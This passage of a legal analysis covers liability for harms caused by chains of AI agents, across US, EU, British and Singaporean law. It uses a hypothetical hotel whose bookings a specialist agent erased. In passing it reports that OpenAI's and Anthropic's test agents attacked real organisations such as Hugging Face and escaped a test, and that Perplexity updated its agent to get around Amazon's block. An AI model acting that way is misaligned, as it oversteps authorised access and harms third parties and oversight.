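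Arguing that other labs have the same problem probably wouldn't help OpenAI much. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugboat owners provided radios at the time, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. OpenAI's improvements since July are less useful to a claimant, because California doesn't allow later safety measures as proof of earlier negligence. That rule wouldn't normally keep out evidence of what OpenAI knew beforehand.

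OpenAI could argue that others helped cause the harm. The package store, made by the company JFrog, had flaws that nobody knew about. Hugging Face's systems had flaws too, and some of its users had left their credentials in public. These weaknesses would not necessarily break the causal link between OpenAI's conduct and the harm, since the agents were searching for such weaknesses. An unknown flaw is weak evidence of carelessness, but if Hugging Face had been careless, its share of the fault would reduce its compensation without eliminating it.

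Showing a recoverable loss may be the hardest part of a negligence claim. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), businesses near Los Angeles sued for income they had lost after a leak from a gas storage site drove thousands of residents away. The California Supreme Court rejected their negligence claims because they had suffered no injury or property damage and had no special relationship with the gas company. The hotel's €12,000 loss looks very similar. Hugging Face could argue that the agents damaged its property when they altered its systems and forced it to rebuild servers, but a court might treat the repair costs as a purely financial loss.

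The CFAA covers costs of this kind, but only if there was intent. A negligence claim doesn't require intent, though it may not cover those costs. Unlike the hotel, Hugging Face might also have a contract claim, because OpenAI was one of its customers.

### Can a website refuse a customer's agent?

Nobody argues that OpenAI's agents had permission to enter Hugging Face's servers, so the dispute there is about intent. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the AI company Perplexity deliberately built an agent that shops on Amazon, and the two companies disagree about whether the agent has permission.

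The agent is part of Perplexity's web browser, Comet, and can find and buy products at the request of a customer who is logged in to Amazon. Amazon sued Perplexity in federal court in California in November 2025, under the CFAA and section 502. It alleged that Perplexity disguised the agent as an ordinary browser, kept sending it into customers' accounts after Amazon had told the company to stop, and released an update to get around the block when Amazon blocked the agent. Perplexity mainly argues that the agent acts for the customer and should be able to do whatever the customer can.

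In March 2026, at an early stage of the case, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's site. She found that Amazon was likely to prove that the agent had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, put the order on hold later that month. Both orders are temporary, and neither decides who wins the case.

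Chesney's reasoning follows *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures ran a website that collected people's social media contacts in one place, and its users let it into their Facebook accounts. Facebook sent the company a letter telling it to stop and tried to block its access, but the company continued. The Ninth Circuit held that after the letter, the users' permission was no longer enough to authorize that access. The court compared Power Ventures to someone who borrows the key to a friend's safe deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The bank can refuse to let him in even though he has the friend's permission.

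The comparison is less convincing for a shopping agent, which usually does only what the customer could do by hand. Amazon's interest in keeping customers on pages where it can show them advertisements is very different from an interest in keeping out a shotgun. But Amazon may also have to deal with wrong orders and security problems that an unknown agent causes. If the agent hides what it is, Amazon can't apply different rules to it.

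The rule also has limits. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit concluded that collecting data from public web pages probably doesn't violate the CFAA, even if the website objects. An agent that compares hotel prices without logging in is therefore much less likely to violate the CFAA than one that changes a booking.

If Amazon's view prevails, an agent will need permission from both the user and the website. The tokens described earlier can prove the user's permission, but they don't oblige the website to accept a particular company's agent. In a chain, the website might accept the first agent but refuse the specialist that the first agent picks. Websites could protect themselves from agents they don't trust, but large websites could also shut out competitors.

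None of this would help the hotel, even if American law applied. Its reservation system accepted changes from outside software, and the hotel had never told the Singapore company to stay away. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who took money to search a police database did not break the CFAA, because he was allowed to use that database. His reason for searching it did not matter. By the same reasoning, the specialist agent was allowed into the reservation system, and its serious mistake there does not change that. The CFAA also covers intentional damage, but there is no sign that anyone intended to erase the bookings.

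### When is a software vendor its customer's agent?

*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether the company that supplies a decision-making tool can be liable along with the company that uses it. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

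Workday replied that it wasn't the employer. But the federal laws against job discrimination also cover an employer's agents, in the legal sense. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the claim proceed on this basis. If Mobley's allegations were true, employers had let Workday decide whom to reject and whom to move forward, which is a traditional part of hiring. Lin distinguished this from a spreadsheet that only sorts applicants by criteria the employer has chosen. She also warned that treating software decisions differently from human ones could gut the discrimination laws.

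In May 2025, Lin allowed the age discrimination claim to go ahead as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could join. Neither ruling decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

The case shows how someone can pursue a claim against a company further back in a chain. Under Lin's approach, the employer remains responsible for its hiring, and the vendor can also be directly liable. Mobley didn't have to prove at this stage that Workday meant to discriminate, because some discrimination claims depend on a tool's effects. Such claims avoid the problem of intent that arises under the CFAA.

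But the argument depends on what the vendor's tool does and on the wording of the discrimination laws. A company that only supplied the language model inside a screening tool could argue that no employer had delegated any hiring decision to it. Most other laws don't extend liability to a company's agents in the same way. The hotel could use Lin's reasoning to argue that the French company had delegated the change of dates to the Singapore company, but it would still need a law that gives an outsider a claim for lost bookings.

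## What do EU, British and Singaporean rules say?

From 9 December 2026, new EU rules will let people claim compensation for harm from defective software without proving that anyone was careless. The guest who lost his family photographs may be able to claim, but the hotel will not, because the rules compensate only individuals, not companies, and exclude purely financial losses.

### Software as a product

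The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 directive that left it unclear whether standalone software was a product. The new definition includes software and, according to the preamble, applies whether a program runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. The specialist agent on its server in Singapore can therefore be a product. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, according to DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal*.

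Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside any business is exempt. The preamble also excludes mere information, which may matter more for chains of agents. In a 2021 case under the old directive, a reader was hurt after following an Austrian newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, which should have said minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A company whose agent passes on a false statement might argue that it, too, supplied only information. That argument looks weaker when the agent acts, for example by overwriting a week of bookings.

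Member states must write the directive's rules into their own laws by 9 December. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Hesse, 2026) reports that Germany's new product liability law takes effect that day and expressly covers software and AI. If another state misses the deadline, an injured person there generally can't rely on the directive against a private company, although courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

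The directive originally covered only products put on the market after 9 December. A correction in May 2026 added those put on the market that day. Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules, so the directive would apply to the hotel case only if the companies released their agents on or after 9 December, or perhaps if a major update turned an older agent into a new product.

### Who would have to pay for the photographs?

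A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take into account the foreseeable effect of other products that people may connect to it. A court therefore couldn't judge the French company's booking agent in isolation, since the company built it to work with other agents.

| Who can be liable | When | In the hotel case |
|---|---|---|
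| Manufacturer | Its product is defective | The French company for the booking agent, the Singapore company for the specialist |
| Component manufacturer | Its component made the product defective, and the product's manufacturer added or approved it | The American developer, for the model in the booking agent |
| Importer or authorised representative | The manufacturer is outside the EU | Possibly nobody |
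| Fulfilment service provider, such as a warehouse | As above, with no importer or representative in the EU | Nobody |
| Distributor | Nobody can identify a liable company in the EU, and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of a request | A business that resells the specialist's services |
| Anyone who substantially modifies a product without the manufacturer's approval and then supplies it or puts it into use | The modified product is defective | A travel firm that rebuilt the booking agent for another purpose |

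The French company could also be liable for a defect in the specialist. A manufacturer must pay for damage caused by a defective component if it connected the component to its product or consented to the connection. A component can be a digital service that the product needs for one of its functions. The specialist could count as one because the booking agent couldn't change dates without help.

It is less clear that the French company consented. According to the preamble, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible. The company could rely on this, since nobody there had heard of the specialist. The guest could reply that the booking agent did much more than allow a connection, because it searched for the specialist, accepted the terms and handed over the job. No court has decided this question, and the directive's usefulness for chains of agents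 may depend on the answer.

If the guest loses that argument, he can still sue the Singapore company. But the company supplied its agent directly over the internet, so there may be no importer in the EU to sue instead. The manufacturer of the hotel's reservation system may be easier to sue, because that system let one request erase a week of bookings and deleted the folders itself.

### How the directive eases proof

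The guest must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. But once he has presented enough facts to make his claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and can require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would matter a lot for a log of thousands of tool calls.

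If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. Once a defect is established, the court presumes causation if the damage is typical of such a defect. In especially complex cases, a claimant who faces excessive difficulties only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

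The guest would have a good case against the Singapore company. Moving one booking is an ordinary use of its agent, and erasing all the other guests' bookings looks like an obvious malfunction. Refusing to hand over its records would count against the company.

His case against the French company is harder, because the company can disclose only the evidence it has, and its log ends at the word "completed". The directive does not impose a general duty to keep logs, so a company that records very little has little to disclose. A court might then be more willing, however, to find that the guest faced excessive difficulties.

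### Updates and continuing control

Under the 1985 directive, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. This defence suits products that stay the same after sale better than agents, which their builders can change every week. The new rules keep the defence, but it doesn't cover defects caused by software, updates or a lack of necessary safety updates if the cause was within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that can supply updates counts as having control.

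Suppose the French company replaces the model in its booking agent in March, and the new version leaves reservation numbers out of handoffs. The company can't defend itself by showing that the agent worked well in January. It can't use that defence either if the agent always had this flaw and the company never fixed it.

A manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, including while it controlled the product. That would be hard to prove for a missing reservation number, because in 2025 Cemri and colleagues had already documented agents that withheld information or failed to ask for it. Member states can restrict or remove this defence, within limits.

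The guest has three years to sue, starting when he knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the identity of a liable company. In a chain of agents, he may discover the damage long before he can identify a liable company. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market.

### Collecting everything from one company

Companies that are liable for the same damage under the directive are jointly and severally liable. If both agents were defective and caused the loss, the guest could therefore claim all of his compensation from the French company. He wouldn't have to prove how much each agent contributed, which removes much of the difficulty that Srinivasan describes. A third party's mistake doesn't reduce what a company owes, though the guest's own fault can. Contracts can't limit his rights, but they can affect who ultimately bears the loss.

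### Which losses are left out?

| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The guest's photographs | Yes | Private data |
| A traveller's laptop, used for both work and leisure | Yes | Only property used exclusively for work is excluded |
| The hotel's booking records | No | Professional data |
| The hotel's €12,000 in lost income | No | No injury, private property or private data involved |
| €420 that a traveller spends on the wrong room | No | Purely financial loss |

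Even the guest might win very little. The directive covers all financial losses from the destroyed data, but photographs with no copy can't be restored and may have had no market value. Their value was sentimental, and the directive leaves it to national law whether to compensate that kind of loss. German law generally does so only in limited cases, such as bodily injury. The directive will probably matter more when an agent controls something that can injure people.

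The hotel would have to sue under ordinary fault liability, which the directive leaves in place. If German law applied, a claim for purely financial loss would usually fail. German courts protect established businesses only against interference directed at the business itself, and a court might see the erased bookings as an accident rather than interference of that kind.

The hotel could also argue that the agent damaged its property. A German appeals court accepted in 1995 that deleting data can damage the disk that holds it. But if the hotel's records were on its software supplier's servers, the damaged disk would not be the hotel's.

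### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act is meant to prevent harm, and authorities enforce it with fines that do not go to victims. It can still help a claimant indirectly, because a court could presume a defect in a product that breaks one of the Act's safety rules.

The Act places most duties on the provider, which is the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. Most of these duties apply only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives the examples of tools that sort job applications, score exams or decide who gets a loan. The provider of such a system must manage its risks, document it, build in logging and make human oversight possible. The deployer, the business or public body that uses the system, must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep the logs it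 controls for at least six months. A hotel booking agent is probably not high-risk, so these logging duties would not have produced the missing records from Singapore.

According to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026), a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own brand on a third party's system, substantially modifies the system or repurposes it for a high-risk use.

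This division is a poor fit for an agent that picks its tools while it works. Suppose an employer uses a recruitment agent, which finds another company's agent online and has it rank the applicants. The provider of the recruitment agent was supposed to assess and document the system before selling it, and to have written agreements with the suppliers of its tools. But it can't sign an agreement with a company its agent hasn't found yet. The second company may have built its agent to rank restaurant reviews. That agent has now been repurposed for a high-risk use without any person deciding to do so, and the employer may not know.

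The provider could avoid much of this by restricting the agent to an approved list of tools. That would make the system easier to document and much safer, but the agent could no longer use a specialist the provider had not anticipated.

### High-risk duties arrive later

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation 2026/1744, delayed most of the high-risk duties on companies. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before many of those duties were due to start. Duties for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Duties for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, start in August 2028, a delay of 12 months.

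The duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system was not delayed and has applied since 2 August 2026, as Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. Until the postponed duties apply, a claimant can't use a breach of them to establish a defect. The new product liability rules will therefore lack one of their intended aids to proof for almost a year, and for longer with AI in products such as medical devices.

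### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

EU rules for developers of general-purpose models, which include large language models, already apply. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce the risks those models pose. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 and sent its first requests for information later that month, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

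The attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents soon tested these powers. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In November, the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

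On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A company that broke the rules could be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales.

The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Lawyers quoted in October thought this exemption covered the tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested the Commission could instead treat the incidents as evidence that the companies had failed to assess risks during internal research. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. Neither company had planned such a test, but their agents attacked real organisations.

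The Product Liability Directive would be of little use in such incidents, even to an individual whose private data the agents had destroyed. It applies only to products put on the EU market or into service there, which probably excludes a model that escapes from a test in California.

### The liability directive that the Commission withdrew

In 2022, the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's carelessness caused what the AI system did. Both businesses and individuals could have used the directive to claim for any loss that national law compensates.

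The hotel would have gained only a little from this. The agents were probably not high-risk, so the hotel couldn't have used the disclosure rule, and national law would still have decided whether it could claim lost income. The proposal mainly addressed the second gap, the difficulty of proof, and did little about the third.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. The attacks by AI agents revived the argument, and members of the European Parliament (MEPs) debated it on 22 October 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Politico's account. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and wanted the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable.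 She wanted a liability act that also covers development and testing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested a similar idea for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP who had led Parliament's work on the Digital Omnibus, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules, some of which are not yet in force. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, has also argued that the Act is sufficient, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). But in Jahangir's interview, Uuk names Axel Voss, a German centre-right MEP, among those who see gaps in the law.

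Kokalari's reply doesn't really answer the demand for compensation, because victims receive nothing from a fine under the AI Act. Van Sparrentak's comparison is stronger for testing than for products on sale. From 9 December, a company whose defective software burns down someone's home will be liable much as the maker of the charger would be. Restoring the old proposal would not achieve everything van Sparrentak wants, because that proposal still required fault.

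### Britain relies on older law

Britain still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which put the EU's 1985 directive into British law. The Act imposes strict liability for defective goods, but it is doubtful whether software supplied without a physical object counts as goods. The Act also does not cover damage to business property. In 2025 the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, announced a review of whether the product liability rules suit digital products and AI.

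The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that explains how English law applies to new technology, published a draft statement on liability for AI harms in January 2026 and invited comments. In its view, an AI system can't be liable because it has no legal personality. A company also can't be vicariously liable for an AI system, as it can for an employee, because vicarious liability requires a person who did wrong. The companies and people behind the system can still be liable under ordinary contract and negligence law.

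The hotel would therefore have to find a company that was itself careless. The Taskforce's statements don't bind judges, but they can influence them. In 2019, the High Court adopted its analysis when it treated bitcoin as property.

English law would probably also reject the hotel's claim for lost income. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), workmen carelessly cut the power cable to a steel factory. The factory recovered the value of the metal in its furnace and the profit on that metal. It couldn't recover the profit on four more batches it had no power to melt. The hotel's lost income from empty rooms looks much more like the profit on those four batches, unless a court treats the erased records as damaged property.

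### Singapore's framework and its courts

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, deals with agents directly. It recommends that companies limit an agent's tools and access before deploying it, and require human approval at important points. Companies should also test how agents behave together, monitor them in use, and make sure users know what an agent can do. Several of these measures would have helped the hotel, especially a limit on how many bookings the specialist could change.

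The framework is voluntary, and an injured party can't sue a company for ignoring it. Companies remain legally responsible under existing law for what their agents do, and a court could treat the framework's recommendations as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

Singapore has no general strict liability law for defective products, so the hotel would have to prove negligence. If it had to show what a company knew or intended, *Quoine v B2C2* (2020) might be relevant. Two trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate, and the Court of Appeal had to decide whether one side knew of the other's mistake. The court looked at what the programmer knew, because the programs only followed fixed rules. That reasoning is harder to apply to an agent that decides its own steps.

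Singapore may be the most favourable of these countries for the hotel's claim for lost income. In *Spandeck* (2007), the Court of Appeal adopted a single test for negligence claims, whatever the type of loss. A claimant must show that the harm was foreseeable and that the parties were close enough for one to owe the other a duty of care, and there must be no policy reason against such a duty. The building contractor who brought that case lost, and the hotel could lose too. But the specialist agent worked directly in the hotel's records, and the hotel could argue that this made the two companies close enough.

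## Which country's courts and law apply when the chain crosses borders?

The hotel first needs a court that is allowed to hear the case. That court decides which country's law applies, so the hotel can't pick Singapore's law just because it may be the most favourable. If the hotel wins, it also needs the judgment enforced by a court in a country where the company has money. For example, a Singapore court might refuse to enforce a German judgment against the Singapore company.

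### Which EU courts can hear the case?

In the EU, jurisdiction depends mainly on where the defendant is based. Under the Brussels I Recast regulation (European Union, 2012), claimants can normally sue a company in the EU country where it is domiciled. FIDH's *Under what conditions will an EU Member State court recognize jurisdiction?* explains that this can be the country of its registered office, central administration or principal place of business. The hotel can therefore sue the French company in France.

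For a tort, claimants can also sue an EU company in another EU country "where the harmful event occurred". In *Bier* (1976), a Dutch nursery alleged that a French mining company had damaged its plants by dumping salt into the Rhine. The EU's Court of Justice held that the nursery could sue either in France, where the mining company dumped the salt, or in the Netherlands, where the damage occurred. The hotel could likewise sue the French company in Germany if its loss occurred there.

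These rules don't cover the Singapore company or the American developer. With a few exceptions, each EU country applies its own national rules to defendants from outside the EU. German courts, for instance, accept a tort claim if the defendant acted in Germany or the harm occurred there. The European Commission concluded in 2025 that the lack of uniform rules creates "unequal access to justice", according to the European Association of Private International Law's *The European Commission Issues Its Report* (2025). The Commission plans a formal review, which the Asser Institute expects to cover non-EU defendants and financial loss (*European Commission publishes long-awaited report on Brussels I bis Regulation*).

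National rules also affect whether the hotel can sue both companies together. The regulation lets a claimant bring closely connected claims in the home court of any one defendant, but only against defendants domiciled in the EU. French courts apply a similar national rule to companies from elsewhere, but German law has no general equivalent. France may therefore be the hotel's best chance of suing both companies in one court.

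Consumers can sue at home more easily, but only the company they have a contract with. The traveller could sue the French company in Spain, because it sells to consumers there. She couldn't use the same rule against the Singapore company, whose terms the booking agent accepted without her knowledge.

### Where does a financial loss occur?

Salt damages plants in a particular place, but the hotel lost only money and data. A court could locate that loss at the hotel, at its bank or at the data centre that stored the bookings. Hartley, in *Jurisdiction in Tort Claims for Non-Physical Harm Under Brussels 2012, Article 7(2)*, points out that the place of the damage isn't always clear when the harm isn't physical.

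The Court of Justice has at least ruled out follow-on losses. In *Marinari* (1995), staff at a bank in Manchester refused to return an Italian customer's promissory notes and alerted the police. The customer couldn't sue in Italy merely because he later felt the financial effects there. Cases in which the loss itself was financial or had no physical location have had mixed results:

| Case | What the claimant lost | Where the damage occurred |
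|---|---|---|
| *Kolassa* (2015) | An Austrian investor's money, held in an account in Austria | Austria |
| *Universal Music* (2016) | Money a Dutch company paid because of a Czech lawyer's drafting error | Czech Republic |
| *flyLAL* (2018) | A Lithuanian airline's ticket sales | Lithuania, the affected market |
| *Apple* (2025) | Extra money that users of the Dutch app store allegedly paid | Netherlands |
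| *Wunner* (2026) | An Austrian player's stakes at an unlicensed Maltese online casino | Austria |

In *Universal Music*, the Dutch company had paid from a Dutch bank account, but the court held that this alone was not a strong enough connection. The hotel has a much stronger connection to Germany because its rooms stood empty there. *flyLAL* is the closest precedent because it treated lost sales as damage in their own right. It concerned competition law, but Ganado Advocates' *Jurisdiction in the digital marketplace* reports that the court in the Apple case also treated users' overpayments as direct damage. A German court would therefore probably accept the hotel's claim against the French company.

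In *Wunner*, the player sued two directors of the casino's operator, and the court placed the damage in the country where he lived, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Online games of chance* (2026). EAPIL's *CJEU* (2026) notes that the court treated the harm as a violation of interests protected by Austria's gambling ban, rather than as lost money. The decision may therefore not apply to every online harm, and it may help a guest who lost family photographs more than a hotel that lost income.

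The Court of Justice doesn't seem to have decided where the loss occurs when data are deleted. If it occurred at the data centre, the hotel might have to sue in Ireland because its software supplier happened to store the bookings there. The supplier could also keep copies in several countries or move them overnight. In *Wintersteiger* (2012), a trademark case about an online advertisement, the court refused to rely on a server's location because that location was too uncertain. It treated the advertiser as having acted in the country where it was established. By the same reasoning, the French company's agent acted in France, even if a cloud provider ran it in another country.

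### Which law would an EU court apply?

Courts in every EU country except Denmark use Rome II, *Regulation (EC) No 864/2007* (2007), to decide which country's law applies to most torts. A French court and a German court should therefore choose the same law for the same case, and it can be the law of a country outside the EU.

Under the general rule in Article 4, the court applies the law of the country where the direct damage occurred, wherever the event that caused it took place. The rule has exceptions for cases where both parties live in the same country and for cases "manifestly more closely connected" with a different country. For the hotel, the general rule probably leads to German law, and the server's location in Singapore makes no difference.

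German law is worse for the hotel because it usually rejects claims for purely financial loss, while French law has no general bar on them. The hotel can sue in France, but a French court would probably still apply German law.

Article 5 has a different rule for damage caused by products. The court goes through three countries in order and picks the first in which the product was marketed:

1. the country where the injured person lives;
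2. the country where someone acquired the product;
3. the country where the damage occurred.

If the company could not reasonably have foreseen that anyone would market such a product in that country, the law of its own country applies instead.

Suppose the guest who lost his photographs lives in Stuttgart. If the French company also sells its booking agent in Germany, German law applies to his product claim. If it sells the agent only in France and Spain, the court must consider where the agent was acquired. The guest never acquired it, but the traveller did, in Spain. Article 5 doesn't settle whether her purchase counts when the victim is a bystander. If her purchase counts, Spanish law would apply, which compensates non-financial harm more readily than German law.

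The hotel could try the same argument, since Article 5 is not limited to consumers or to strict liability. Spanish law has no general bar on claims for purely financial loss either. So whether the hotel recovers its €12,000 could depend on whether a French company advertises in Germany. The company would reply that Article 4 applies because the hotel is complaining about how the company ran a service.

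The rule is even harder to apply to the specialist agent. Its agent card is available worldwide, but being reachable from Germany may not count as being marketed there. The specialist's customer was in France, which points to French law. If the court instead chose Singapore law, the guest could not rely on the EU's strict liability rules.

Under Article 14, the parties can agree on the law after the damage has happened. Businesses can also agree beforehand, if they negotiate freely. It is doubtful that an agent negotiates freely when it accepts a company's standard terms. Neither kind of agreement can affect the rights of third parties like the hotel and the guest.

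Rome II does not cover violations of privacy or personality rights, including defamation, so each country applies its own rules to them. If the specialist had published the guest's photographs instead of causing their deletion, a German court would normally apply the law of the country where the company acted, unless the guest chose the law of the country where the harm occurred. If a chain both leaks and deletes a customer's data, a court could therefore apply two different laws in one lawsuit.

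The applicable law also determines who has the burden of proof and which presumptions help the claimant, but the court's own procedure governs how the parties obtain evidence. If one company pays the whole loss, its right to recover a share from the others depends on the law that made it liable to the victim. The French company might have to pay under German law and use the same law to seek contributions from the company in Singapore.

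### How American courts approach the same questions

An American court needs personal jurisdiction, meaning power over the defendant, to hear a case. A company can face any kind of claim in the states where it is "at home", usually the state where it is incorporated and the state where it has its headquarters. Courts in another state can hear a claim against it only if it deliberately directed its conduct at that state and the claim relates to that conduct.

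If the hotel were in Colorado instead of Germany, the Singapore company could argue that it never chose Colorado, because another company's agent brought it the job. In *Walden v. Fiore* (2014), the Supreme Court held that jurisdiction requires the defendant's own contacts with the state, and that harming someone who lives there isn't enough. The hotel could reply that the company's own agent had changed the records of a Colorado business.

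The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025) gives the hotel some support. The court let a Californian sue the Canadian company Shopify in California because its software had collected data from his phone, even though Shopify used the same software everywhere. But Shopify allegedly knew that the phone was in California, while nobody at the Singapore company had heard of the hotel. The agent had the hotel's name and may have had its address, so a court would have to decide whether to attribute that information to the company. The decision also doesn't bind courts in Colorado.

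Colorado and roughly half the other states use the "most significant relationship" test to choose which law governs a tort. The court considers where the injury occurred, where the conduct that caused it occurred, where the parties are based, and where any relationship between them was centred. It weighs these factors by importance instead of counting them. In the Colorado hotel's case, the conduct took place in France and Singapore and the parties had no earlier relationship, so the place of injury would probably determine which law applies.

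Not every state uses this test. California courts apply the law of the state or country whose policies would be harmed more if its law were not applied. If the German hotel sued the model developer in California, AB 316, which bars the defence that an AI acted autonomously, would help the hotel only if the court chose California law. The developer could also ask the court to dismiss the case because Germany is a more suitable place for it. American judges give less weight to a foreign claimant's choice of an American court than to a local claimant's.

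### Will another country enforce the judgment?

Inside the EU, enforcement is fairly simple. French authorities must enforce a German judgment without a separate approval procedure, and a French court can refuse only on limited grounds, for example if the defendant had no chance to arrange a defence. The same rules apply to judgments against companies from outside the EU. If the hotel won against the Singapore company in Germany, the hotel could try to seize money that French customers owed the company.

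Elsewhere, the main treaty is the *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments* (2019) from the Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH), an intergovernmental organisation that drafts treaties on cross-border legal questions. According to the HCCH membership table, the convention is in force for the EU except Denmark, and for the United Kingdom, Ukraine, Uruguay, Albania, Montenegro and Andorra. The United States signed it in 2022 but has not ratified it, and Singapore and China have not signed. Kosovo ratified it most recently, on 30 November, according to HCCH's *Kosovo ratifies the 2005 Choice of Court and 2019 Judgments Conventions* (2026), and it should take effect there in December 2027.

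Even if Singapore joined, the treaty would do little for victims of agent chains. A judgment qualifies if the defendant lived or was based in the country whose court issued it, or argued the case there without contesting jurisdiction. Otherwise, a tort judgment generally qualifies only if the harm was death, physical injury, or damage to or loss of tangible property, and the act that directly caused it occurred in that country.

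The hotel's claim would fail both conditions because lost income isn't tangible property and the specialist agent acted from Singapore. The result would be the same if the company were based in London, where the convention has applied since July 2025. The convention also excludes privacy cases and lets courts refuse to enforce punitive damages. It still allows countries to enforce other judgments under their own laws.

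Under Singapore's own law, courts generally enforce a foreign money judgment only if the defendant was present or resident in the foreign country or submitted to its courts. The Singapore company could therefore ignore a German lawsuit with little risk to its assets at home. Singapore does belong to an older treaty, the 2005 Choice of Court Convention, which bound 38 states and the EU by March 2026, according to the *HCCH Monthly Update* (2026). This treaty covers cases where the parties agreed to use one country's courts exclusively, so it might help the French company, but not the hotel, against the Singapore company.

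### Whom should the hotel sue?

| Defendant | Court | Law | Likely claim | Main obstacle to payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French company | France, probably also Germany | Probably German | Careless design of the booking agent | German limits on claims for financial loss |
| Singapore company | Singapore, probably also Germany, perhaps France | Depends on the court | Failure to limit what the specialist could change | Enforcement, if the hotel sues in Europe |
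| American developer | Its home state, perhaps Germany | Probably German | Careless design of the model | Little evidence of fault, high legal costs |
| Traveller | Spain, if the hotel markets its rooms there | Probably German | Breach of the booking contract | She did nothing careless herself |

(The hotel also has a contract with the supplier of its reservation system, and that claim would depend largely on the contract's terms.)

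The French company is the easiest to sue and to collect from, but the hotel would probably lose under German law. The hotel would have a better chance if it persuaded the court to apply Spanish or French law, or to treat the deleted records as damaged property.

Suing in Singapore might avoid the German limits. Singapore courts generally require a claim over a foreign tort to succeed under both Singapore law and the law of the place where the tort occurred. If the tort occurred in Singapore, only Singapore law matters. To decide where it occurred, judges ask where, in substance, the events behind the claim took place. The hotel would emphasise that the company built and ran the specialist in Singapore, and the company would emphasise that the erased bookings and empty rooms were in Germany. The server's location could help the hotel considerably in a Singapore court, whereas an EU court would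 largely ignore it when choosing the law.

Singapore courts can also order a company to produce documents before a lawsuit begins, which could reveal what the specialist did. But a small hotel would need lawyers on another continent. If it had a 30% chance of recovering its €12,000, the claim would be worth €3,600 before legal costs, so many owners would sensibly give up.

### Whom should the guest sue?

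| Defendant | Court | Law | Likely claim | Main obstacle to payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | Germany | German and EU law | Breach of contract or data protection law | Proof of fault, and the hotel's own losses |
| Maker of the reservation system | Its home country, probably also Germany | German, if it sells there | Defective product | The photographs' low market value |
| French company | France, probably also Germany | German, perhaps Spanish | Defective product | Doubt over its responsibility for the specialist |
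| Singapore company | Singapore, probably also Germany | German, French or Singaporean | Defective product, or negligence under Singapore law | Enforcement in Singapore |
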